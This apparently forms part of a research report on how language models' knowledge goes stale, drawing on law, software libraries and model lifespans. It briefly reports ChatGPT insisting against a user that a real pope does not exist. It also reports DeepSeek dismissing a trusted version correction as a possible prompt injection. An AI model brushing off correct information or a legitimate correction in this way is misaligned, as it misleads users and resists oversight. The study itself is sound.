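Later exchanges give clearer evidence about stored knowledge. On 31 October 2025, nearly six months after Leo's election, ChatGPT told a reporter that "there has never been a Pope Leo XIV", according to National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI*. Claude and DeepSeek also denied that he existed, while Gemini and Perplexity identified him correctly. ChatGPT gave the right answer when the reporter told it to search the web, which suggests that its first answer came from the weights.

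ChatGPT failed to mention the new pope to one user. It told another, who had supplied the correct name, that anyone who had mentioned a Leo XIV to them might be joking or "genuinely misinformed". It told a third that Leo had been elected, but falsely added that Francis, who had died, had resigned for health reasons and was living quietly in the Vatican.

A model's training data can end months before the model is released, so a release date after an event doesn't establish that the data covers it. The article nevertheless reassures GPT-5 users that their model has information about Leo because it came out in August 2025, after his election.

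## Statutes and court precedents

Before 2025, a German tenant contesting a landlord's notice of termination had to object in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. Laws usually change on a date that anyone can look up, whereas a medical belief can lose support over many years.

Legislatures normally publish a change before it takes effect, so a model's training data may include rules that start after its cutoff. But the old text stays online, and even official sites can present it as current. In 2018 the French prime minister ordered ministries to archive obsolete circulars (instructions to officials on how to apply the law) on the government's legal website. According to *Indicateurs de suivi de l'activité normative* (French government's general secretariat, 2022), this removed 65% of the circulars listed as "in force". Training data collected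 from the site a year earlier would have included both current and obsolete circulars with that label.

### How often legislatures amend a code

French lawmakers amended an average of 20% of the articles in the tax code each year from 1990 to 2008. The figure comes from a 2008 study cited in *Vingt et unième rapport annuel*, the 2010 report of the Commission supérieure de codification, which oversees France's legal codes. The yearly count ranged from 458 to 1,528 articles. The code itself had 2,326 articles in January 2008, and even the lowest count is about 20% of that, so the average probably also covers the code's annexes.

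Other official figures are roughly similar. In a 2010 reply to *Question écrite n° 66040*, a written question from a member of the Assemblée nationale, the budget minister put the tax code's "instability rate" at 21% for 2008 and 14% for 2009. This rate is the number of changes divided by the number of articles, so an article amended three times counts three times. An earlier question to the Assemblée nationale cites a 2006 finding by the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, that more than 10% of the articles in the labour and tax codes changed each year.

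If lawmakers amend 20% of articles each year, the share that has changed after two years depends on which articles they amend. It is 20% if they amend the same articles both times, 40% if they amend different ones, and 36% if each year's articles are a random selection.

The share of statements that become false is smaller, because many amendments leave the main rule alone. The commission warns that its count of changes treats the alteration of a few words the same as the replacement of a whole section of a code. Amendments also often add text without removing any. Brown calculates that until 2021 the median bill in the US state of Utah added 1,500 to 1,800 characters to the state's laws and deleted at most a couple of hundred. The French tax code grew from about 347,000 words in 2002 to 796,000 in 2022. A model that learned the shorter version might state a rule correctly but omit a newer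 exception.

Reorganising a code can make a citation outdated while the rule stays in force. In 2008 the French labour code went from 5,431 articles to 10,178, although its word count fell by an eighth. Such reorganisations mostly split and renumber existing rules. A model trained on the old numbering would cite the wrong articles or ones that no longer exist.

Laws also change at different rates, and those rates vary over time. France's electoral code hardly changes, while its tax code was updated 60 to 80 times a year from 2005. In the United States, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that laws written by politically diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. In the United Kingdom, amendments to existing legislation fell from 34,681 in 2005 to 25,708 in 2011, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Number of changes to existing legislation fell 16% in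 2011, says report* (2012). Those counts can't be turned into an expiry rate without the total number of provisions.

Some tax thresholds change every year, while others stay fixed for years. The standard deduction for a single American taxpayer was $14,600 for 2024, $15,750 for 2025 and $16,100 for 2026. The British personal allowance has been £12,570 since April 2021. A threshold that is set annually can also change during the year. The American deduction for 2025 was $15,000 until Congress raised it in July, so a model trained that spring would have learned the wrong amount for 2025.

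### How often courts overrule precedents

In common-law countries such as the United States, courts also make law through precedents, earlier decisions that they follow in similar cases. A court can overrule a precedent by declaring that courts should no longer follow it. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) explains that lawyers therefore have to check that a case is still "good law" before they rely on it.

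Courts rarely overrule precedents. *The Hazards of Precedent* (Keckler, 2005) examined about 50,000 opinions that the Illinois Supreme Court issued between 1819 and 2005. Of these, 721 (1.4%) were no longer good law, including 413 that courts had overturned. If the court issued its opinions at an even pace, their average age was about 93 years, so roughly one opinion in 6,000 stopped being good law each year.

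A model's answers about precedents probably expire faster than that, because people ask mostly about famous opinions, which are also challenged more often than routine ones. Courts can also narrow a precedent without overruling it. The rate in Illinois also varied over time. Keckler found that all precedents faced an unusually high risk between about 1950 and 1964, when the court seems to have become more willing to correct its own rules instead of leaving that to the legislature.

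The US Supreme Court overrules its decisions more often than it used to. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a list of 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases. Of these, 65 date from 1882 to 1953, slightly less than one a year, and 154 from 1954 to 2025, about two a year. The list includes only cases in which a majority of the court explicitly said it was overruling a decision.

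Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, found that citations to a precedent fall by a roughly constant proportion each year. Like the cited half-life of a scientific journal, this decline measures how much people use a text. Chang and Miller treat it as a loss of force, but an old precedent that nobody cites can still be binding.

### A test on German statutes

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested what models answer when a statute has changed. They took successive versions of provisions from six German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act, and used Gemini 3 Pro to write short legal cases whose outcome was meant to depend on the version. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked 697 cases and kept 312. Some of the rejected cases had the same outcome under both versions, and others were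 based on purely editorial changes.

Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, which is later than the training cutoffs of the two models tested on them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant objects by email ten days later, and the landlord calls the objection invalid because it lacks a handwritten signature. The law required one in December 2024, but the version in force in February requires only "text form" (a readable message in a lasting format that names the sender), so the email is valid.

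Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version it applied. A legal expert separately graded 192 answers from across the study, and these grades largely agreed with the model's (correlation 0.85).

Without sources, the two models averaged between 0.08 and 0.21 on the reasoning and version criteria. With open web search, they averaged between 0.25 and 0.67 across the four criteria. With retrieval limited to the law in force on the relevant date, they averaged between 0.78 and 0.88. The table shows how often the models earned full marks.

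| Model | Source of information | Outcome | Reasoning | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | None | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Retrieval filtered by date | 83% | 46% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 24% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Retrieval filtered by date | 83% | 50% | 71% |

(The retrieval rows are for the version of the system that chose provisions from a table of contents.)

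GPT-5.1's 40% for outcome is worse than it looks, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, and a coin flip would get about half of those right. A model that applies the old rule does worse than a coin flip, because the researchers chose cases in which the old rule gives the wrong result.

The 0% for reasoning is harder to attribute to age alone. On questions about earlier law, which its training data should cover, the newer GPT-5.2 earned full marks for reasoning only 12% of the time. German provisions may be hard to recall precisely, whatever their date. Questions about provisions that hadn't changed would help separate the two causes, but the test has none.

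When given no legal texts, GPT-5.1 answered all 115 questions, while Claude declined 22. The instructions were to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient, so a model could reasonably have declined every question.

The date filter finds the date in the question and excludes every version of a provision not in force on that day. The model names the statute that applies, and the system then selects provisions, either by comparing their text with the question or by showing the model a table of contents to choose from. The two selection methods did about equally well. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter.

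These conditions favour retrieval. The system searched the same collection of statutes that the researchers had built the questions from. Every question also contained a date that software could find, but people asking for advice may not mention when something happened. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes either, so the researchers relied on a private website.

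### Applying today's law to old facts

The other 197 questions test the opposite error, which is applying current law to past events. In one, set on 3 March 2017, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who seems drunk, without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time. A rule that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves for certain traffic offences, so a model that applied current law would wrongly call the order lawful.

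In another case, an auditor negligently approves a company's false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for a company like this one is now €1.5 million, which would cover the whole loss.

Courts usually judge an event by the law in force when it happened, and tax offices treat past years the same way. The newest text is therefore often the wrong one for a dispute about events from years ago. Some laws do apply retroactively, and many countries give defendants the benefit of a later, milder criminal law. Still, the correct answer about the blood sample normally stays correct, like the name of a past office-holder.

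Prior and colleagues gave these questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. When a question turned on a single provision, the average outcome score ranged from 0.37 to 0.54 without sources, from 0.42 to 0.67 with web search, and from 0.48 to 0.83 with retrieval filtered by date. Web search raised the share of fully correct outcomes from 35% to 64% for Claude but lowered it from 50% to 47% for GPT-5.2.

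With web search, the models also scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones. No other setting showed a statistically significant gap. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages, which contain the current text. They call their overall evidence for a bias towards new law mixed, because the models showed no clear preference for it without web search. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) also criticises legal search systems that don't filter by date.

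Choosing the right version of a statute is difficult for models even when a question asks for nothing else. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best score was 61%, compared with 93% when the question named a version and asked whether it was in force on the date.

Part of this difference comes from how the models wrote their answers. The most common errors in the first task involved only the label that identifies a version, and GPT-5.4 often left the label out. The second task is also easier because it needs only a yes or no. But reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score on the second task from 67% to 91% without raising its score on the first, so models may be better at checking a version that someone gives them than at naming the right one.

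### Recognising an overruled precedent

The text of a precedent doesn't change when a court overrules it. In 1987 the US Supreme Court decided in *Booth v. Maryland* that juries considering a death sentence could not hear how the murder had affected the victim's family. The Court overruled that decision in 1991, in *Payne v. Tennessee*, but someone who reads only *Booth* won't learn that.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can identify which earlier case an opinion overruled. Each question came with the full text of the overruling opinion, so the dataset mainly tests reading comprehension. Prior and colleagues, who call the dataset "LLMs Overruled?", instead describe it as a test of bias towards newer law.

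Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case correctly for 73% of the opinions, and GPT-5 did so for 71%. *Payne* overruled two earlier decisions, and a model that named only one of them got no credit. The median opinion is about 17,600 words long.

When the question named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 did slightly better and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly denied the overruling in 55 of the 236 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42% of the time, mainly because it answered "unknown" in 131 cases. Both models correctly rejected every claim that an earlier case had overruled a later one, which requires only comparing the years.

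GPT-5 found the overruled cases for 82% of the opinions since 1954 but for only 35% of those before 1882. The earliest group has just 17 pairs, so the 35% figure is rough. Qwen3 scored 2% overall. That is so low for a capable model given the relevant text that the test's set-up may be partly responsible. The results for the two best models are still a reason for caution, because a model that finds the opinion that overruled a precedent may not recognise what the opinion did.

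### Who would notice an outdated answer

An invented case is fairly easy to expose, because a judge or opposing lawyer can search for it and find nothing. A repealed law is harder to catch, because the text is real and the quotation may be accurate, so the reader also has to check the dates.

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about false material that AI produced in legal filings and other documents. Of 50 decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 39 involved fabricated material, usually a case that doesn't exist. Only two are labelled as involving repealed law.

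In one of the two, *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a lawyer in Colorado relied on a repealed law. The same filings cited four fabricated cases and misrepresented four others. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. In the other, before an administrative tribunal in Quebec, a person without a lawyer relied on repealed law and also misquoted and misrepresented legal rules. The database doesn't name the AI tool in either case, so the repealed law could have come from a model's weights or from an old web page.

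Two in 50 is a poor estimate of how often AI leads people to cite outdated law. The database collects decisions about hallucinated material, and both filings contained other errors that gave the court a reason to look closely. If a filing's only error is citing one repealed provision, the court may miss it or treat it as an ordinary mistake.

Many of the people who use AI in court have little legal training. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in the database by the start of June 2026, about 60% of them involving people without a lawyer. Lawyers face the problem too, even with specialist tools. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve legal documents, gave false information at least 17% of the time. That figure covers false information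 of all kinds, not only outdated law.

Most legal questions never reach a court. If the German tenant asks a chatbot whether his landlord was right to reject the email, and the chatbot applies the outdated 2024 rule, the tenant may give up his objection and move out. The landlord believes the same rule, so he has no reason to correct the answer.

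## Software libraries and package versions

Outdated code is often easier to notice than an outdated legal rule, because it stops with an error message. Most programs depend on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other people maintain and publish in numbered versions. Version 0.6.0 of the numerical library JAX removed a function called jax.tree_flatten. A model that learned from older code may still use the function in code it writes, and the programmer will see an error when running the program.

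Knowledge about software can also expire without causing a program error. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers take over computers running the Java logging library Log4j. Programs with an affected version ran exactly as before, but the statement that the version was safe had expired. The flaw had existed since 2013, so its discovery added evidence about something already true, as the streptokinase trial did, whereas removing a function changes the world, as an election does.

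### How often interfaces change

A library's interface, or API, is the set of functions it offers and the inputs they take. By a common convention, an upgrade may break existing code only if it changes the first part of the version number, such as from 2.4 to 3.0. Maintainers often don't follow this convention. *Breaking Bad?* (2021) found breaking changes in 20.1% of Java library upgrades that should have been harmless. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found them in 28.6% of such upgrades for the Go programming language.

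If a library publishes four such upgrades a year and each has a 20% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one break is 59% within a year and 83% within two. As with medical guidelines, we can infer little about a single part from the rate for the whole. In the Go study, other programs used only 3.1% of the features that changed, although those changes may have affected a third of the programs.

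Maintainers often deprecate a function before removing it, which means they tell programmers to stop using it and usually name a replacement. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries. The study ran an unchanged old call to each one on successive releases until August 2025. In the release that announced the deprecation, 68.6% of the calls still worked, but at least 73% had failed by the end of the study. A model's outdated code may therefore run for some time, perhaps with a warning, before it breaks.

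### How long security flaws stay unknown

Public databases give each known security flaw an identifier, called a CVE, and list the affected versions. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median delay of about 71 months between the first release with a flaw and the flaw's publication for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. For Java, the average delay is 2,104 days (5.8 years) among the Apache libraries in *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) and almost six years in *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025). *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports a longer delay for RubyGems, the Ruby registry, than for npm, and says the delay in both registries tended to grow over time.

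These figures include only flaws that someone has found, and they start from the first affected release, while a programmer may choose a much later one, so they are not half-lives. Suppose a flaw goes unnoticed for 71 months in a library with evenly spaced releases. On the day the flaw becomes public, the affected releases range from brand new to 71 months old and average about three years old, and they all go out of date at once.

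Someone choosing a version needs a survival curve that starts at that version's release, and *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) defines one. The share of packages affected also matters, and in the npm study, 21.6% of about 1.08 million packages had at least one known flaw in their own code or in the packages they depend on.

### The versions that models name

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose safe library versions. They gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and asked for code with a comment naming the version of each library. They looked up every version in a February 2026 database of security flaws. In a second round, they asked for a separate file listing the libraries, a format in which programmers often leave versions out.

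With the comments, between 37% and 56% of tasks had at least one library version with a known flaw. But when a model named no version, the researchers counted the newest release. This probably explains why Django 6.0.1 tops their list of flawed versions that models "specified", since it is newer than almost all the models' training data. The results least affected by this rule are from the four models that named a version more than 90% of the time, where the range was 46% to 52%.

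Even these figures don't measure staleness alone, because the newest releases can have known flaws too. GPT-5.4 named versions for 95% of its library uses in the comments, and 41% of the uses had a known flaw. In the separate files, it named versions for only 6% of uses, and 22% had a known flaw even though nearly all the uses without a named version were counted as the newest release. About half of the flawed uses would therefore have remained with up-to-date versions. The study also included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so its rates are too high for Python code in general. Even when a library has a flaw, a program may never use the part that contains it.

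Many of the versions didn't work either. The researchers tried to install each set of libraries under Python 3.12 and ran an automatic check for errors such as calls to missing functions. Depending on the model, only 20% to 63% of tasks passed. Failed installation was the most common problem, although the lowest score, from MiniMax-M2.5, also reflects many syntax errors in its code.

An old package version can still work on an old system. On a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers passed the check under Python 3.10 but only 34% under Python 3.12, which had dropped a component that many older packages need for installation. To test whether the versions caused the failures, Wang and colleagues kept the code fixed and replaced versions that failed to install with others up to three releases away. This solved the installation problem in 17% to 55% of the cases they tried.

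About 11% of the versions in the comments did not exist, so they were made up rather than out of date. For example, several models named version 4.8.0 of the image library opencv-python, but its real version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74.

### Why old versions dominate

For each model, the median version it named came out 9 to 31 months before its cutoff. Kimi K2.5 had the shortest lag, with a median release date of July 2023 and a cutoff of April 2024. Qwen3.5 had the longest, with a median release date of June 2023 and a cutoff of January 2026. The two median release dates are only one month apart, although the cutoffs are 21 months apart.

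The exact lags are uncertain. Developers publish no cutoff for six of the ten models, including these two, so Wang and colleagues asked the models for their cutoff dates. Kimi's answers included 95 versions released after its supposed cutoff. The researchers interpret such answers as guesses about the next version number, but Kimi's training data may run later than that date, in which case its true lag is longer than nine months. Three-quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, which may have steered the models towards older versions.

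The models tended to name the same few popular releases. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the versions they named for requests, a library for fetching web pages, and version 1.24.3 made up 43% of those they named for NumPy, a numerical library. The ten most common flawed versions accounted for 26% of all flawed choices.

A version that has been out for years appears in more tutorials, forum answers and project files than a recent one, so a model is more likely to name it. The older version is also more likely to have a known flaw, because researchers have had longer to find one.

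The dates of the flaws support this explanation. Between 72% and 91% of them, depending on the model, were public before the model's cutoff. The share was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cutoff was 13 months before the date of the flaw database. Most of the exposure therefore comes from a model's tendency to choose old versions, which is already present when its training data ends. As with retracted papers, the warning is usually in a different document from the item it concerns. For example, a project file that lists requests 2.31.0 contains no warning about a flaw reported later.

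The lag adds to the model's knowledge age. GPT-5.4's cutoff is August 2025, and the median package version in its answers was about 16 months old by then. In December 2026, the model's knowledge age will be 16 months, but that median version will be about 32 months old.

### Which remedies worked

Wang and colleagues then changed the prompt. First they told the models to avoid versions with known flaws. Then they listed the most recent version of each expected library without known flaws or, if every version had some, the one with the fewest. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one known flaw.

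| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid flawed versions | Given a list of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction had almost no effect, because a model can't follow it without connecting version numbers to those versions' flaws. The list worked much better. Some risk remained because about 9% of the libraries had no flaw-free version and the models added libraries that weren't on the list.

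The list also made the code work more often. On tasks with ready-made tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 7% to 46%, which suggests that its package versions had caused most of the failures. The pass rate for GPT-5.4, whose versions had usually installed without trouble, stayed at just under half. Adding descriptions of the libraries' functions to the prompt improved results little further.

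Moving to a safe version can break code. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), a study of real software projects, 36.8% of the versions with security flaws that AI agents chose could be fixed only by upgrading to a new major version, compared with 12.9% of those that people chose. A programmer who upgrades may then have to deal with functions that the new version removed.

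### Remembered and documented interfaces

Giving a model the right version number doesn't ensure that it writes code for that version. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 interface changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and tested 11 models with earlier training cutoffs. They told the models what had changed and asked for an example that used the new interface.

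With only a short description of the change, the models tried to use the new interface in 75% of the examples, and 43% of those attempts ran. With the full documentation, the shares rose to 93% and 66%. Multiplying the shares gives overall success rates of roughly 32% with the description and 62% with the documentation. When the researchers also told the models to reason step by step and check their own code, the share of attempts that ran rose to 74%.

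The study presents these failures as a conflict between what a model remembers and what it reads, but that can explain only some of them. With documentation, the code ran in 58% of attempts when a function had changed and 64% when the function was new, even though a new function has no older form to remember. Among the examples that ignored the change even after the extra checking, only 16% used just the old interface. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards, the best being GPT-4o mini, so some of the failures probably reflect limited programming ability.

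*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) includes a test, VersionExec, that runs generated code with both older and newer versions of the same libraries. This makes for a cleaner comparison because the task stays the same and only the version changes.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write code for a library version they have probably already seen. Each of the 328 problems names a Python library version from 2014 to 2023, and the solution must pass tests the model can't see. One problem requires a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with an option called "bw", which that version had deprecated in favour of two others.

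The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt. Their training data probably covered these versions, so the age of the data alone can't explain the errors. The models had trouble matching what they had learned to the right version, much like the medical models that gave the same advice regardless of the year in the question.

Running the code helped more than reading documentation. GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% of the problems unaided, 58.5% with retrieved documentation and 63.4% when it could see the error from a sample test and try again. Agents that could search the web also usually did better when they could run code. With one search tool, running code raised GPT-4o's success rate from 25% to 50%.

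### Agents that look versions up

A coding agent is a model that can edit files, run commands and test the result. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two current agents on 60 programming tasks that didn't mention any library or version. The researchers ran each task three times and counted an agent's version choice as stale if it excluded the newest release as of 2 October 2026.

| Source of packages | Claude Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
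|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated builds) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Wang and colleagues found old versions of Python libraries everywhere, but neither agent chose one here. This doesn't necessarily mean the models' memories have improved. Agents usually add Python and JavaScript libraries with a command that finds the newest release and records its number, so the model doesn't have to recall it. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, has no such command. Both agents typed its version numbers from memory and were out of date every time. For one common component, they wrote version 4 when the newest was 7.0.1.

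Earlier models did even worse with build components. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that most of those that four GPT and Llama models recommended did not exist.

Many versions that aren't the newest are still safe. Agents also chose some old versions deliberately. For a project that had to run on a 2011 version of Java, both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language because newer ones wouldn't work. In the study of real projects, 2.46% of agents' decisions about libraries introduced a version with a flaw that was already public. That rate was higher than people's but far below the rates in the study of ten models, which covered only libraries with recorded flaws and didn't let the models look anything up.

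Sharma and colleagues also built a program that checks each version number an agent tries to save against the package registry. If the number is out of date, the program blocks the change and supplies the newest one. With this check, Opus ended on the newest release in 93% of stale runs and DeepSeek in 96%.

In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to manipulate a model. In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist", much as ChatGPT had denied that there was a Pope Leo XIV. Opus never treated the correction as an injection, perhaps because its software labels these messages as coming from a trusted source.

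A lookup can also return old information. DeepSeek twice consulted a search index for Java packages that was out of date. In another run, it found the newest release of a database connector, 26.7.0, but chose the older version 9.7.0 "for predictability".

### What a machine can and cannot catch

Outdated statements about software are easier to detect automatically than those about law or medicine. A package registry lists every version with its release date, so a short program can check whether a version number is current. Running code can also directly test a claim about a library's interface. By comparison, Germany has no official archive of its past statutes, and judging whether a medical recommendation still holds takes a panel of experts.

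Running code exposes only the errors that a test covers. When GPT-4.1 could see the sample tests in GitChameleon 2.0 and correct its work, it passed 77% of those tests but only 63% of the hidden ones. Before the corrections, the two rates had been almost equal. A library's behaviour can also change without causing an error. In 2019 the machine-learning library scikit-learn raised the default number of decision trees in one of its methods from 10 to 100. Older code still ran but gave different results.

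Security checks can only catch flaws that someone has found and reported. If the npm median applies, half of the flaws that eventually become public stay out of the databases for almost six years or longer. The newest version may also be unsafe. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in the two latest releases of the compression tool XZ Utils, and people who had kept an older version were unaffected. Even after a flaw is disclosed, there may be no safe version yet, since the median time to a fix for the Apache libraries was 99 days.

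Software's advantage over other fields disappears when a model gives advice in prose. If a programmer asks which of two libraries is better for a new project, a model may recommend one that was popular in its training data but is no longer maintained. The library still installs, the code runs, and the newest version may have no reported flaws, so the programmer may not notice that the advice is out of date.

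## Estimating how much of a deployed model's knowledge is out of date

How many of a model's answers are out of date depends on how fast the facts change and how old the model's knowledge is when someone asks. Developers publish most of the dates needed to work out that age.

### Knowledge age from release to shutdown

The newest models come out only a few months after their cutoff dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's cutoff as June 2026 and its release date as 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a model that came out on 3 September. The gap was longer for earlier models. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023, and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* gives its cutoff as September 2021.

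A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for both.

Models then stay in service for a year or more. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each active model an earliest retirement date one year after its release. Anthropic has retired or is about to retire nearly all its 2025 models, each after 12 to 15 months. OpenAI's models have often lasted longer. By the dates on endoflife.date, which tracks when companies stop supporting software, GPT-4 lasted 43 months and GPT-4o will last 32. GPT-5 will last only 16, until OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026.

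Service lives may not be shrinking as fast as that suggests, because only some recent models have a shutdown date, and those are the short-lived ones. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has no shutdown date yet. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice, so GPT-5.2 will probably last 18 months or more.

The table shows how old a model's knowledge is on its first and last day of service. The dates for two of the models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. OpenAI has set no end date for GPT-6 Astra, but Amazon's cloud service will offer it until at least September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*.

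| Model | Training cutoff | Release | End of service | Knowledge age in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 18 to 62 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | August 2024 | January 2027 | 10 to 39 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 4 to 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | June 2025 | October 2026 or later | 5 to at least 20 months |
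| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | June 2027 or later | 4 to at least 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 or later | 4 to at least 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 or later | 2 to at least 14 months |

These end dates are for the API, which other companies' programs use to access a model. Chat apps can drop a model much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). That was 11 months before the end of GPT-4o's API service and six months after GPT-5's release.

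Old models stay in use partly because people depend on them. The first time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it brought the model back after some paying users asked for more time. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers objected to losing models they had spent a long time adapting to their needs. The oldest knowledge is therefore likely to be in other companies' products, where users often can't tell which model is answering.

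Some models have no retirement date. OpenAI published the weights of GPT OSS 120B in August 2025, and anyone who downloaded them can run the model for as long as they like. Its stated knowledge cutoff is July 2024, so even its newest knowledge is already 28 months old.

### Why knowledge often ends before the cutoff

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for some models. Its article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that Claude Haiku 4.5 learned from data up to July 2025. Anthropic gives the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", as February 2025. In early December 2026, the model's knowledge is 16 months old by the first date and 21 months old by the second.

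Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, which it doesn't name. When the model came out in September 2026, its knowledge was about six months old on some subjects and may have been 20 months old on others.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it without access to the training data. The method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which is low when the text closely resembles what the model learned from. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

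Three models trained on a collection that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia all matched that month's version best. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model matched versions from 2019. FalconRW's developers left out Wikipedia's own site, but their model still matched articles from around January 2020 because other websites had copied them.

Cheng and colleagues traced the lag to two causes. First, new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the training data, saves pages as they stand when it visits, including copies of articles that other sites made years earlier. Second, developers remove duplicates with software that misses near-copies. If a web archive saves an article in five different years and editors change a few sentences between saves, all five versions may remain in the training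 data. If they do and the developer adds one current copy, five of the six versions the model learns from are old.

*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, reports that the researchers could confirm such explanations only for models with public training data. They also tested some models whose training data is secret but couldn't check those results.

The New York Times articles in the same study showed no such lag. Perplexity on them began to rise in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. News articles usually stay unchanged after publication, whereas editors keep revising encyclopedia articles. People also revise clinical guidelines, statutes and software manuals, so a model may know last year's news and still follow an older edition of a guideline. The comparison is incomplete, however, because the researchers tested news only on models whose web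 data ended by 2020, and the largest Wikipedia lag was in a later model.

Perplexity also depends on wording, which changes much faster than facts do. A model may predict the 2019 version of an article better than later versions and still correctly answer questions about what happened in 2022.

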